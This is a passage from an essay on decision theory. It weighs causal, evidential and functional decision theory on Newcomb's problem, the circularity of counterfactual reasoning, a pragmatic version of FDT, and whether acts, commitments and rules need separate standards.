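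Greene suggests that a causal decision theorist could respond by changing the list of options. Neither city is better than the other, so the agent has to break the tie. Her real options are then to break it in a way Death can predict or to pay for a way Death can't, and paying is better. The survival figures are a good reason to look for such a list, but she has to draw it up herself.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle whether EDT or CDT is right, because the two theories agree in normal circumstances. He rejects CDT partly because it is more complex than EDT. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. But EDT needs the tickle defence to get the usual answer about Fred, and CDT doesn't, so it isn't obvious which theory is simpler once we count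 that defence as part of EDT.

### Whether counterfactuals can justify themselves

All these tests use counterfactuals. To apply them, we ask what would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise, how she would have done if she had followed another theory, or what would have happened to a patient in the other group of the trial. Leong thinks this is unavoidable. In *$1000 USD prize* (2022), he offered $1,000 for the best post about his claim that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning.

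He starts by rejecting Lewis's view that other possible worlds literally exist, and concludes that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. They may be built into how people think, in which case we can study them only by using them and describing what we find. Or they may be a tool that people adopted because it was useful. To justify the tool, we would have to imagine using other tools in various circumstances, which is itself counterfactual reasoning.

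Leong considers the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify using them is different from needing them to understand what they are. He answers that someone could follow rules for manipulating symbols without having the concept of a counterfactual, but wouldn't understand what she was doing. Even to describe the rules, she would have to say things like "if given this string of symbols, do that". This answer isn't convincing, because such an instruction can be an ordinary conditional about the strings she actually receives. It needn't imply anything about what would have happened if she had received others.

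The winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), accepts that people invented counterfactuals but denies that they invented causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what actually happens to them determines which ones leave descendants, so nobody has to imagine an alternative. In a world with causes and effects, this process favours organisms that reason causally.

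This is a good reply to Leong because it explains where counterfactual reasoning came from without assuming that anyone was already doing it. But it doesn't show what an agent should vary. Evolution varies an organism's DNA, which affects its whole makeup, and never a single act alone. If predictors read DNA and left food for one-boxers, one-boxers would have more descendants. Our ancestors probably met few such predictors, so their success is a poor guide to Newcomb's problem.

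A commenter on Leong's post thinks we can escape the circularity by appealing to our purposes. On this view, the circularity is in our models and not in the world, so we can stop asking for justification once a model does what we need. The commenter admits that the circularity returns if someone asks why we use these counterfactuals rather than others.

Purpose settles only some cases. An insurer who has to pay out the players' winnings should let the prediction vary with the act, because she wants to know how much one-boxers usually receive. But a one-boxer and a two-boxer have the same purpose, to get as much money as possible, and still disagree about what to hold fixed.

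Nesov proposed deriving dependence from the code of the agent and the world, rather than starting from within counterfactual reasoning. He argues that theories which take dependencies as given differ only in their informal guidelines for drawing them, and that for every such theory we can find a problem where the guidelines fail. He is largely right about CDT and FDT. Once we have a graph and know which node to set, their calculations are much the same. They differ on where the arrows go and which node is the agent's decision.

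Leong would be wrong if Nesov's own method worked in general, because an agent could then find out what depends on its decision using only ordinary logic. Nesov's criticism of other theories is more persuasive than the method he offers instead, which so far works only for small programs written out in full. Even for those, the result can depend on the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

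### Getting by without a full definition

Some defenders of FDT try to make it usable before anyone has defined subjunctive dependence. Demski suggests looking at UDT, which he considers a more concrete version of the same ideas. Under UDT, the best policy has the highest expected value according to the agent's initial probabilities. He says this is well defined for single-player games, where we can draw every possible sequence of events and choices as a tree. The definition doesn't yet cover games with several players or agents who are unsure about logical facts. Whoever draws the tree must also have already decided which branches the agent's policy affects.

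Pragmatic FDT, a proposal from 2026, is meant for less tidy situations. It doesn't define when two processes compute the same function. Instead, the agent does the following:

1. She finds the act that CDT recommends and works out its expected utility. This is her default.
2. She looks for processes in the world that seem to match her own decision process, perhaps with the inputs and outputs relabelled.
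3. For each candidate, she finds the response that would be best if the other process responded in the same way. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best result is better than her default, she acts on it. If not, she follows CDT.

She looks for matches using ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both processes on a wide range of inputs, and running randomised checks on a predictor's record. MacAskill's foreign calculator matches ours once we relabel the minus signs. If some process in the US economy happened to match her reasoning, she could ignore it unless she could identify the match and profit from it.

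In Newcomb's problem, suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the predictor's simulation matches her, and that the closed box is empty if it doesn't. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and her default of taking both is worth $1,000, so she should take one box if *p* is above 0.001. In the lesion case, no test shows that the gene depends on people's decisions, so she smokes. She also takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction only on her nationality.

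This is an improvement because it replaces an undefined relation with tests that people know how to run. But in the third step, the agent assumes that if she chose differently, the matching process would have responded differently too. A two-boxer can agree that the match is perfect and still reject this assumption. Pragmatic FDT shows how to apply FDT's outcome rule in practice, but does not strengthen the argument for it. The proposal's author also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will make different decisions, and that the method would fail against a predictor that rewarded the agent for choosing her second-best response.

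### One rule or several

The same proposal compares Bomb with extortion. A criminal can lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only if he predicts that it will pay. A company that always refuses is therefore rarely attacked. If the criminal wrongly predicts that it will pay, the company loses its data and would have done better to pay. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to keep a commitment when doing so is no longer beneficial.

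*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes that FDT is about which commitments to have. If so, it may not compete with CDT at all. MacAskill takes a similar view. He compares FDT to chess advice, such as not bringing the queen out too early, which helps a player reach checkmate. He treats CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to him to be asking which procedure an agent should run. He expects the answer to be messy, because no human brain could carry out the full calculations of any of these theories and the best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would want his child to follow something else.

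He proposes that we judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, perhaps because other people can tell who is a cooperator. This amounts to using a different set of alternatives for each question, so the insurer, the designer and the editor who blames Professor Procrastinate can use different sets without contradicting one another. McNamara similarly holds that context determines whether to hold the past or the laws fixed.

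The main argument for a single rule is that an agent makes only one choice. Someone who sees the bomb can't take both Left, as the best sort of agent would, and Right, which is the best act. MacAskill accepts that an act can be irrational even though it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Defenders of FDT find this position unstable. An agent who follows CDT and expects to meet predictors would want to replace CDT with something like FDT before the predictors made their forecasts, which seems a good reason to doubt that CDT is the correct theory. An agent who follows FDT would see no reason to change.

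But CDT recommends the change only while it can still influence the forecast. Before a negotiation, someone might sensibly take a pill that makes her stubborn, but that wouldn't make it sensible to be stubborn once the negotiation is over. It seems right to use different rules for planning, predicting and assigning blame, because people want to know different things in each case. Having several rules doesn't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, though, because one-boxers and two-boxers both claim to say what the agent should take now.
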